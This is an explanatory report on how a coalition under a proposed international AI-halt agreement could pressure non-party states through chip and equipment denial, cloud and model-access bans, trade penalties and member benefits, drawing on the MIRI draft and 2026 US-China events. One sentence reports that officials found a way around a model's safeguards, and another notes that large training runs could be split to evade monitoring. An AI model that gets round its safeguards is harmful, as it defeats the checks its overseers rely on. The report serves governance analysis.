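# Pressure on States Outside an International AI Agreement

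## Why states outside an AI agreement matter

Several researchers have drafted international agreements to limit the development of dangerous artificial intelligence. Under these drafts, governments promise one another to forbid certain AI work on their own territory and let others check that they have done so. Some governments will not make that promise. A state that refuses to sign, signs but never ratifies, or joins and later leaves is a non-party, meaning that the agreement does not bind it. The states that join and apply the agreement's rules in their dealings with everyone else form the coalition.

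In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out one such agreement in fifteen articles with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit whose researchers argue that building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with present methods would probably end in human extinction. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

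They argue that a halt confined to the leaders would not last, because rivals would catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might draw level in around six months, and that a US–Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years. These rough figures date from 2025 and presumably apply to followers who can keep buying chips. Much of the draft is meant to restrict those purchases.

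### What the drafts restrict

Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The MIRI draft bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer's government must report the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, the further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues added this limit because the weights of many large models are already public, and although nobody can prevent their use, a government can still prevent heavy modification.

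The ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is below the computation used to train state-of-the-art models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of that period, took about 3×10^24 FLOP. The draft sets the threshold low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation each year. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed the same ceiling, with regulation starting at 10^21 FLOP.

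Limits on training would be unenforceable if anyone could own a large number of chips in private, so the MIRI draft also regulates hardware. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips) is a covered chip cluster, which must be kept in a declared facility and monitored. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that many, though a well-funded university laboratory might.

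The figure of 16 comes from a short calculation. An H100 performs roughly 2×10^15 operations per second in the 8-bit number format. A training run typically uses about half of that capacity, so 16 chips deliver about 1.6×10^16 operations per second. At that speed, a run takes 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. The owner of an undeclared cluster just under the limit could do small experiments in private, but few owners would wait long enough to break the ban. The post-training limit is easier to break because the same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks.

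By the same calculation, a thousand H100s running without supervision in a non-party state would pass 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. In about four months they would reach 10^25, a level that roughly thirty models had passed by 2025. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce anything dangerous. At the same price per chip, the thousand H100s would cost about $31 million, which a small state or a moderately rich company could pay, so price alone will not keep outsiders below the thresholds.

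Finally, the draft restricts research on training methods that sharply reduce the computation a powerful general model needs, on methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and on better AI chips or ways of making them. It does not restrict work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis.

### Why chips are the usual handle

Chips are the easiest input to a frontier model for governments to count. People can email algorithms across borders, and researchers can travel on tourist visas, but frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips that draw a great deal of power in one place. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

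The chips also come from very few firms. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the process requires. Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. A coalition that included the home states of these firms could decide who receives new hardware, although China is developing its own supply chain.

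Algorithmic progress makes chip controls less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a training run that now takes 10^24 FLOP, or two years on sixteen H100s, would take about 4×10^21 FLOP, or three days. A month after the draft appeared, MIRI published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*; at that rate, the two-year run would shrink to twelve days after a single year. How long chip controls can delay outsiders therefore depends heavily on a disputed number. The research restrictions are meant to lengthen that delay, but they apply only inside the coalition, so outsiders remain free to do the research that shortens it.

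### What treaty law allows

States have that freedom under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights "for a third State without its consent". A third State is any state that is not a party to the treaty, and its consent to an obligation must be express and in writing. *Article 34*, a chapter of legal commentary on the convention, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states and notes that it is not absolute. For example, a treaty rule can bind outsiders once it becomes customary international law, but that depends on broad state practice, which a new AI agreement would lack.

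The three kinds of non-party have slightly different obligations. A state that never signed owes the coalition nothing. A state that has signed but not ratified must, under Article 18 of the United Nations convention, refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. A state that withdraws is free of the treaty's obligations from the day its withdrawal takes effect. Because the coalition has no treaty claim to a state's chip clusters and chipmaking equipment after that day, the MIRI draft includes an unusual requirement that a departing state give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable them within that period.

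A state can consent to an agreement's rules without joining it. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues would like a similar arrangement for AI, since no agreement about chips could work without the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

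If an outside state does not consent, the coalition has to act on its own members. The MIRI draft requires a member to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours, but a non-party can refuse. Members also have only modest duties towards outsiders. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, they need not enforce the ban on non-signatories, but they must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures that other members take. Miotti's draft likewise places its obligations on "each State Party". Pressure on outsiders therefore has to work through what members sell, buy, host and share. A member can refuse a sale without anyone's consent, unless another treaty, such as a trade agreement, obliges it to sell.

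### How an outsider can defeat an agreement

MIRI's November 2025 post *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* lists many overlapping problems that non-parties create. Most involve an outside state developing dangerous AI itself, hosting developers from elsewhere, or undercutting members' firms until members leave the agreement.

The most obvious threat is a state outside the agreement that develops dangerous AI itself, and it can do damage well before it succeeds. If members discover such a project, they might try to sabotage it, but a member that has its own chips and doubts the sabotage will work may abandon the agreement and join the race. Research into algorithms and hardware can do slower harm by shrinking the computing cluster that a dangerous project needs. MIRI thinks such research could cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but that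 a state with little computing power would need many years to achieve this.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, which makes it close to universal, and MIRI names adherence at least equal to it as the ideal for an AI agreement. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever signing, and North Korea did so after leaving. A note in the version of the AI treaty that accompanies the book If Anyone Builds It discusses these four cases and compares the danger of one superintelligence in a non-signatory state to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that comparison is right, an AI agreement that did as well as the nuclear one could still fail completely. This conclusion depends on the premise that advanced AI threatens extinction. Someone who expects it to cause serious but recoverable harm can tolerate a few holdouts, as the world has tolerated four additional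 nuclear powers.

Hosting requires much less of an outside state, which needs no AI ambitions or expertise of its own. A member government might secretly move prohibited research to an unmonitored country, or researchers might relocate there on their own. The pool of relevant people is relatively small. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and think the group critical to frontier work probably numbers in the hundreds. If it could obtain the chips, a small state could become a regulatory haven for AI, meaning a jurisdiction that attracts an activity by leaving it unregulated while others restrict it.

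The MIRI draft addresses this with a rule that applies to people and companies across borders. Members may not fund, host, supervise, teach or otherwise assist prohibited research. The commentary gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. The rule covers this arrangement if at least one of the three countries is a member that enforces it. Otherwise the rule does not cover it, and for researchers who have emigrated, MIRI relies instead on the threat of arrest.

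States outside the agreement can undercut its members even without developing dangerous AI. Their firms avoid the costs of monitoring and compliance, so they can offer AI services at lower prices than competitors inside the coalition, who then have a reason to lobby their governments against joining. MIRI expects this reluctance to spread because even responsible firms fear less scrupulous competitors. The coalition also has to monitor outside states that pose no threat, and the expense is hardest on small states, which have small economies and intelligence services.

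This part of the argument is in tension with the same post's claim that states without large numbers of chips could not run existing high-end models at a competitive cost. If the coalition succeeds in denying outsiders chips, most of the cheap competition disappears too. Undercutting is then mainly a danger in the early years, while outsiders still have the hardware they bought before the agreement, or if a large chip-owning state stays out.

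### The four instruments

The designs give a coalition four ways to act on outside states without their consent. Three take something away from states that stay out, and one gives something to states that join. Each works only if the outside state has no adequate substitute for what members withhold.

| Instrument | What members withhold | Who bears the cost | What the target must lack |
|---|---|---|---|
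| Denying chips | AI chips and the equipment to make them | The target's AI industry; members' chip and equipment makers, who lose sales | Its own chip production, a large existing stock, or a route for smuggling |
| Denying cloud computing and AI services | Rented use of chips in members' data centres, and access to members' models | The target's businesses and ordinary users; members' cloud and AI companies | Its own data centres, a provider outside the coalition, or downloadable models that are good enough |
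| Penalising trade | Access to members' markets, for AI services or more widely | The target's exporters; members' importers and consumers | Other customers of comparable size |
| Reserving benefits for members | Supervised computing power, technical assistance, help with costs | The richer members, who pay for the benefits | The means to provide the same benefits for itself, or another patron |

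Each instrument works better against some of the three threats than others. Denying chips limits an outsider's ability to develop or host AI, whatever its motives. An import ban on AI services protects members' firms from undercutting but does nothing to stop a secretive project that has no plans to sell anything. Benefits can persuade an undecided government to join, but they offer little to a developer who expects to profit enormously from superintelligence. The coalition can also hold an instrument in reserve. For example, the MIRI draft denies chips to non-parties from the start but lets them keep renting monitored chips inside member states, with a ban on such rental as a possible later step.

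The coalition can punish a member for breaking rules the member agreed to, but a state outside the agreement has committed no breach for the coalition to invoke. The MIRI draft allows the coalition's governing council to impose extra monitoring on a member that violates the rules, require it to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Under general treaty law, a material breach also entitles the other parties to suspend the treaty in whole or in part.

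Military force is also outside the four instruments, although the draft permits it as a last resort against both members and non-parties. Members agree in advance not to treat a justified strike as aggression. Non-parties have not agreed to this, and under Article 34 the clause cannot take away whatever rights they have under the United Nations Charter. A coalition also cannot lawfully use force to make a state join, because Article 52 of the United Nations convention makes a treaty void if a state concluded it under a threat or use of force that violates the Charter. Article 52 does not mention economic pressure.

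MIRI offers Iran and North Korea as models for handling holdouts, but neither case shows how the four instruments alone affect a state that never joined. Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its opponents used sabotage and, in 2025, air strikes as well as sanctions. North Korea left the treaty, and most of the world then imposed sanctions on it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

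## Denying chips and chipmaking equipment

The MIRI draft sets out chip denial in more detail than the other three instruments. Under Article VI, members may sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment only if the agreement's technical body authorises the sale and tracks the goods. How readily it authorises a sale depends on the goods and the buyer.

| Goods | Sale between members | Sale to a non-party |
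|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Consensus of the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and the equipment for making them | No restriction | Authorisation required |

### How Article VI works

Under a presumption of denial, the licensing authority refuses a request unless the applicant shows a reason to grant it. A hospital in a non-party state might therefore still obtain a few chips. The rule covers both companies and governments outside the coalition.

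Article VI is stricter about equipment than about chips, even for transfers between members. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the effects of a mistaken sale fade, but a chip factory can keep producing for many years. Scher and colleagues particularly fear that a state might join, build up a chip industry, and then withdraw. The Executive Council, which governs the agreement, must therefore weigh that risk and approve each transfer of equipment by consensus, including sales within a single country. The council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, so each could veto the other's new chip factories.

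Members may trade other advanced chips freely among themselves but need authorisation to sell them to outsiders, with no presumption for or against approval. The clause is presumably meant to stop outsiders from building a large cluster from processors not sold as AI chips. It could also be the most burdensome clause for ordinary trade, depending on how negotiators define "advanced", because some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used to make smartphone chips.

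Several supporting rules are meant to keep members' own chips from being diverted. The technical body tracks each new chip from the fabrication of its memory and logic through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared facility. Production stops at any plant the body cannot monitor. Members give fourteen days' notice before moving chips. Broken or surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, which closes off most of the second-hand market. The council may also cap total production each year to stop members from stockpiling chips before they leave the agreement, and the cap would also reduce the number of new chips that could be diverted. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could stop making AI chips altogether if smuggling still proved impossible to prevent.

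Embargoes of this kind have precedents. During the Cold War, Western states coordinated controls on exports of semiconductors and other goods to the Communist bloc through a committee called CoCom. Its members were allies denying goods to a common rival, whereas under Article VI two rivals would run the controls together. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts trade in nuclear technology, is a closer model because both the United States and China are members.

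### Other designs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. A state that signed but let its regulator lapse would presumably lose access to these chips. Belfield would build the scheme in stages, starting with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, then adding custody records and random audits, and later security features on the chips. He would let the largest training runs continue in a partnership between companies and the governments of the United States and its allies.

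In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on the computation anyone may use to train or run AI, enforced partly by law and partly through security features in the chips. In principle, such chips would be safer to sell to a state outside the agreement, because the limit would still apply after the sale. But Scher and colleagues expect that owners could get around the monitoring that current chips allow, and they cite an estimate that good mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. An outside state that held the chips and admitted no inspectors would also have plenty of time to look for weaknesses.

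Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found controls on AI chip exports in only three and controls on chipmaking equipment in only two. They list neither for Aguirre. The three proposals with chip export controls are not independent endorsements, because MIRI researchers wrote two of them and the third, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), draws most of its mechanisms from MIRI's work. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the eight proposals concentrate on supervising chips already under control, which does little about states that never accept supervision.

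### The argument for denial

The case for denying chips has five premises:

- Dangerous AI requires large numbers of specialised chips.
- Only a few firms can make those chips.
- The coalition includes the states with authority over those firms.
- Few chips leak to non-parties.
- The chips that non-parties already own wear out.

If all five are true, an outsider's computing capacity will shrink to a low level without its consent and without inspectors on its territory.

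The need for specialised chips is easiest to defend for frontier models. Belfield thought in 2024 that by 2030 a developer could do a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power. Nobody could assemble a cluster that large from smuggled chips. He also says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for such large concentrations of chips.

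But Belfield and MIRI need denial to do different things. In Belfield's plan the frontier keeps moving, so a state without new chips falls further behind each year, and the leaders may be content with that. In MIRI's plan the members stop advancing, so an outsider only has to reach a fixed level of capability to become dangerous, and the computation this takes falls as algorithms improve. A leak of chips that would be harmless under Belfield's plan could therefore be fatal under MIRI's.

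### Who makes the chips, and where

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the supply chain in 2026 much as MIRI did in 2025, but they also point to packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips use, and no other firm offers it at comparable scale or yield. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Belfield reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

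For now, a state could not realistically get around this concentration by building a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build secretly, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

China does not need a secret factory to make AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it has an emerging supply chain that produces some notable ones. The notes accompanying *If Anyone Builds It* are otherwise very similar but omit this caveat. In late 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under US licence was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their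 own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind".

The low orders show that Chinese buyers will go without a good foreign chip, whether from confidence in domestic ones or under political pressure, but not how good the domestic chips are. Bessent's judgement on that point comes from an official defending the controls. Even if he is right, a country whose chips are years behind can still exceed a fixed limit on computation, because a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Four thousand chips with a quarter of an H100's capacity would roughly replace a thousand H100s, though they would use more power and be less efficient.

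A coalition also needs to include the countries where the key suppliers are based. TSMC is in Taiwan, ASML is in the Netherlands, and the memory makers are in South Korea and the United States. The nearest existing grouping is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains. The US broadcaster VOA (2026) reported in November that the United States and nine partners had signed a Pax Silica declaration that includes a promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies. The signatories include South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands.

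Their absence is weak evidence about what they would do under an AI agreement. The declaration is meant to secure its signatories' own supplies and does not limit AI development. If one of the essential states stayed outside an AI agreement, the others would still have some leverage over it, because the leading AI chips depend on suppliers in several countries. A coalition could refuse to sell new Dutch machines or license American chip designs to Taiwan. But TSMC could keep producing on the machines it already had, possibly for many years.

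### How many chips leak

Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Of the world's 20.2 million or so frontier AI chips, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

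Most of those owners may be lawful, so the figure is not an estimate of smuggling, but it does indicate how easily a dangerous number of chips could go missing. The thousand H100s that could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in twelve days are roughly one chip in 20,000.

Enforcement of today's controls is also uneven. Mint reported in *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* that in November 2026 the US government was investigating an AI chip executive for possible smuggling, but had not put a company tied to her on its trade blacklist. The investigation had not established that any smuggling took place or how many chips were involved, but it suggests that officials were unsure where some controlled chips had gone.

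The MIRI draft would make leakage harder, because inspectors would follow every new chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that such tracking, combined with a presumption of denial, would be technically sufficient today to control new chips. They do not assess the legal, commercial or political obstacles that usually stop governments from enforcing export controls. They also observe that diverting chips in transit becomes easier as the number needed falls. Their scheme finds most existing chips through the declarations that states make when they join, which non-parties do not make.

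### What a small leak adds up to

A small annual leak of chips can build up into a large stock. Suppose, for illustration, that non-parties obtain 10,000 chips and retire 20 percent of their stock each year. If S is this year's stock, next year's is 0.8 × S + 10,000. Whether the stock starts above or below 50,000 chips, it moves towards that level, where retirements equal arrivals (10,000 ÷ 0.2 = 50,000).

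| Years of denial | Starting from no chips | Starting from 200,000 chips | Starting from 200,000, with 10% retired each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 170,000 | 190,000 |
| 3 | 24,400 | 126,800 | 172,900 |
| 5 | 33,600 | 99,200 | 159,000 |
| 10 | 44,600 | 66,100 | 134,900 |
| Eventual level | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

Denial therefore limits how many chips outsiders have but does not reduce the number to zero. Whether a limit of 50,000 is low enough depends on the danger the coalition fears. If the chips were H100s and one developer had all of them, it could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours and reach 10^26 in about 23 days. The same developer would need about 127 years for the training run that Belfield imagined for 2030. In practice, the chips would be divided among many owners in several countries, few of whom could assemble anything close to the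 total. But to keep all outsiders combined to a thousand chips, with a fifth retired each year, the coalition would have to hold leakage to 200 chips a year, which border controls alone are unlikely to achieve.

The retirement rate of 20 percent may also be too high. Scher and colleagues put the life of AI chips at only a few years, but companies that can buy better chips have a reason to replace old ones early. A state under embargo would run its chips until they failed. Halving the retirement rate doubles the eventual size of the stock, as the last column shows, and roughly doubles the time it takes to reach that size.

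A state that expects to stay outside can also stock up while others negotiate. In the middle column, half of the excess over 50,000 takes about three years to disappear, so an outsider with a large initial stock could do a lot of work before denial affected it much. A coalition could reduce this problem by restricting exports before the agreement takes effect, but that might offend states it hopes will sign.

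### If China or the United States stays out

All of this assumes that the United States and China both join the agreement. If China stayed out, it would start with more than a million chips, over twenty times the level at which the illustrative leak settles, and it would have factories to replace some of them. Denial would then mean restricting the equipment, memory and advanced chips that China still wants from abroad. The United States already follows a version of that policy, and it has not stopped Chinese AI development.

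In November 2026 President Trump said that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and could accept selling it none, but that China would then make its own. The Arizona radio station KJZZ reported his remarks in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Denying a rival chips does give its manufacturers a guaranteed home market. But the weak demand for the H200 counts against Trump's argument, since China appears to be developing its own chips even when it can buy American ones under licence. Allowing sales may somewhat delay China's switch to its own chips without preventing it.

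China could also supply other outsiders, which would undermine denial even against small states with no chip industry. It might choose not to, because each exported chip is one fewer for Chinese developers as long as Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand, and because Beijing may not want its neighbours to have dangerous AI. But a coalition that relied on this restraint would depend on the goodwill of a state outside the agreement.

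China can also retaliate. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to end in late November 2026, and its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the latest American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Smaller coalition members would have to expect similar retaliation.

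The opposite case, with the United States outside, would be worse for the coalition. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, is American, as are many of the firms that run leading AI projects. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in theory refuse to make Nvidia's chips or supply the machines and memory for them, but all three rely on the United States for their security, so it is hard to imagine them doing so. With the United States outside, Nvidia would also be free to sell to any other non-party. This is a real possibility, since Trump has declared that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

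Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement cannot work without both countries. They expect that the two together could attract nearly all other states, or hold back those that refused. Chip denial is thus a tool for use after the two countries have agreed, which is the hardest diplomatic step.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

The latest test of that diplomacy was the meeting between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third of the year. There was reason to expect some result on AI. In September the two governments had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Shortly before the summit, Bessent said the two sides would use the talks to find ways to warn each other about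 safety problems and to share methods for testing advanced systems.

The most specific result concerned military AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. China's foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control, but it named no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. Neither government has explained how it would monitor the other's compliance, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

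Trump also announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ called this a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race, but reported no details about their contents or when negotiations would begin. VOA reported that an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, which officials had discussed in September, was still not operating in the days before the summit.

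None of these results limits the training of AI models or commits either country to withhold chips from anyone else. Relations over chips had worsened on 16 November, three days before the meeting, when the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Article VI would make China a joint administrator of chip controls that now mainly target it.

Bessent insisted that the military understanding would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy. In early December, days before a planned fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi's joint statement with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, covered United Nations reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and international courts.

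## Denying cloud computing and AI services

A chip embargo alone does not stop developers from using chips abroad. Cloud providers rent out computing power by the hour, and customers in other countries can use it over a network. A company in a non-party state that cannot import chips could still train a model on thousands of them in a member state, or in a third country that bought them lawfully.

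Chinese companies have used this gap for years. Since 2023, the United States has required a licence to export advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. The requirement also covers their subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Renting the chips, however, appeared to be legal. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of the American cloud providers Oracle and Google.

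Data centres also multiplied near China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American AI chips as Chinese demand for imports collapsed. Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, but customers there had little need for smuggled chips while they could rent computing power from data centres abroad.

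### Three levels of access

A state outside the agreement can rent computing power from a foreign AI company, use the company's finished models through an interface, or obtain a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. A coalition could deny any of these separately.

| What the outsider obtains | What it can do | What the supplier can do afterwards |
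|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Train or run models of its choice | Measure the use of the chips and end the contract |
| A finished model through an interface | Ask questions, build products and run automated agents | Read or log requests and close the account |
| Model weights | Run, copy and modify the model on any suitable hardware | Almost nothing |

Model weights matter most of the three because a supplier cannot take them back. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their developers had published the weights. Outsiders will keep the published models whatever the coalition does. They still need chips to run them, so an embargo limits how many people they can serve, but a business with modest needs could manage with a few chips.

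Freely downloadable models also weaken a ban on outsiders using members' models through an interface. The effect depends on whether members keep improving their models. If they do, as in Belfield's plan, a state that has to rely on old downloads falls further behind each year. If they halt, as MIRI wants, the downloads stay roughly as good as anything members can offer, and the ban does outsiders little harm.

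Using a model through an interface is the least dangerous level of access, since the customer never controls the chips or the weights. But a customer can still collect the model's answers and train another model on them, or use the model to write code for prohibited research. The MIRI draft mainly restricts training, but Scher and colleagues accept that if someone had already trained an AI able to automate much of AI development, governments would have to control its use too. In that case, members could hardly let outsiders use the model while restricting their own citizens.

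### Monitored rental or a ban

The MIRI draft lets non-parties rent monitored chips inside member states. Scher and colleagues add that members could, "if need be", ban non-parties from renting chips or using models through an interface.

An outsider who rented chips under this arrangement would work under the same supervision as a local customer. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show how the chips were used. The operator would declare each job, and inspectors could run some jobs again to check the declarations. They could also slow the connections between chips so that customers could run existing models but not train large new ones. For training runs large enough to need approval, the coalition would also see the code and data in advance. By signing a rental contract, a company from a non-party state would therefore accept much of the inspection that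 its government had refused.

This visibility is the main argument for allowing rental. Another is that rental makes states dependent on the coalition. A state whose banks and hospitals run on rented chips has a lot to lose if the coalition ends the contracts, and little reason to pay for its own data centres. Rental also makes the motive for smuggling clearer. If any ordinary business can rent what it needs, a buyer who smuggles chips probably wants to do something that inspectors would forbid.

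But monitoring rented chips mostly reveals the plans of customers with nothing to hide. A government with a secret AI project would keep it off monitored chips, and might rent chips for civilian work to free its own for the project. Because runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, a customer might also try to divide a large run among many accounts and facilities. This would be slow and awkward with current methods, but inspectors would struggle to recognise it unless cloud providers verified their customers' identities.

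Being able to rent computing power also weakens a state's incentive to join. Scher and colleagues say one reason to join is the right to make and own chips without a protective response from other states. That right matters little to a small state with no chip industry if it can rent all the computing power it wants from abroad. It would have most of the benefits of membership without the inspections or the limits on its researchers.

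A ban on rental would remove that comfortable position. The usual objection is that it would also encourage outsiders to build their own supply. A chip embargo already does this, but under a rental ban the many businesses that had been content to rent could also lobby for a national data centre or a friendlier supplier. This matters less if both the United States and China belong to the coalition, because a small state then has nowhere else to get large numbers of new chips, and lobbying by its businesses would achieve little. If China is outside, a ban would send it customers whose money would help fund its chip industry's growth.

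On balance, the MIRI draft's order of steps seems right. The threat of a ban is useful only while outsiders have something to lose, and a coalition that banned rental on the first day would lose the chance to learn from monitoring what they were doing. A ban is easier to justify against a specific state that shelters a prohibited project. Even then, members would need to act quickly, because a long warning would let the state's companies move their data and buy up old chips.

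### The Fable 5 order

The United States has already cut foreigners off from AI models, though for a different purpose. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, from giving any foreign national access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

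*Why US has restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos*, by Sharma, gives Anthropic's account of the government's reasons. The company understood that officials had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a restricted version of the more powerful Mythos 5. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access.

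The order shows that a government can end the use of a model within hours, but also that it is hard to exclude only some users. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and it did not try to sort them by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many users never log in to the model directly. Companies build it into internal tools and automated agents, which pass on requests from employees and customers whom the developer cannot identify.

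A coalition would have a slightly easier task because it would exclude whole states and could begin by refusing customers with addresses and bank accounts there. People in those states could still get access through resellers and software companies in member states. To prevent this, model developers would have to check their business customers' own users, which would considerably burden members who have done nothing wrong.

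The case is poor evidence about pressure on states, since the order named no state and gave no foreign government a way to regain access by changing its behaviour. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the national security concern in detail, whereas a coalition that wanted holdouts to sign would have to publish its conditions. Sudden orders like this may also lead even friendly governments to prefer downloadable models, which no one else can switch off.

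The government could act against Fable 5 only because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself. American policy on weights has since loosened. In January 2025, BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) announced export controls on certain closed weights (weights the developer has not published). The government never enforced these controls, and in November 2026 it repealed them along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. The same document tightened control of rented chips but removed the standing control on access to weights, the one kind of access that a supplier cannot reverse.

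### The American rule on rented chips

That document is an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, released it on 16 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An interim final rule applies while the agency is still collecting comments, and the comment period for this one runs until 19 January 2027.

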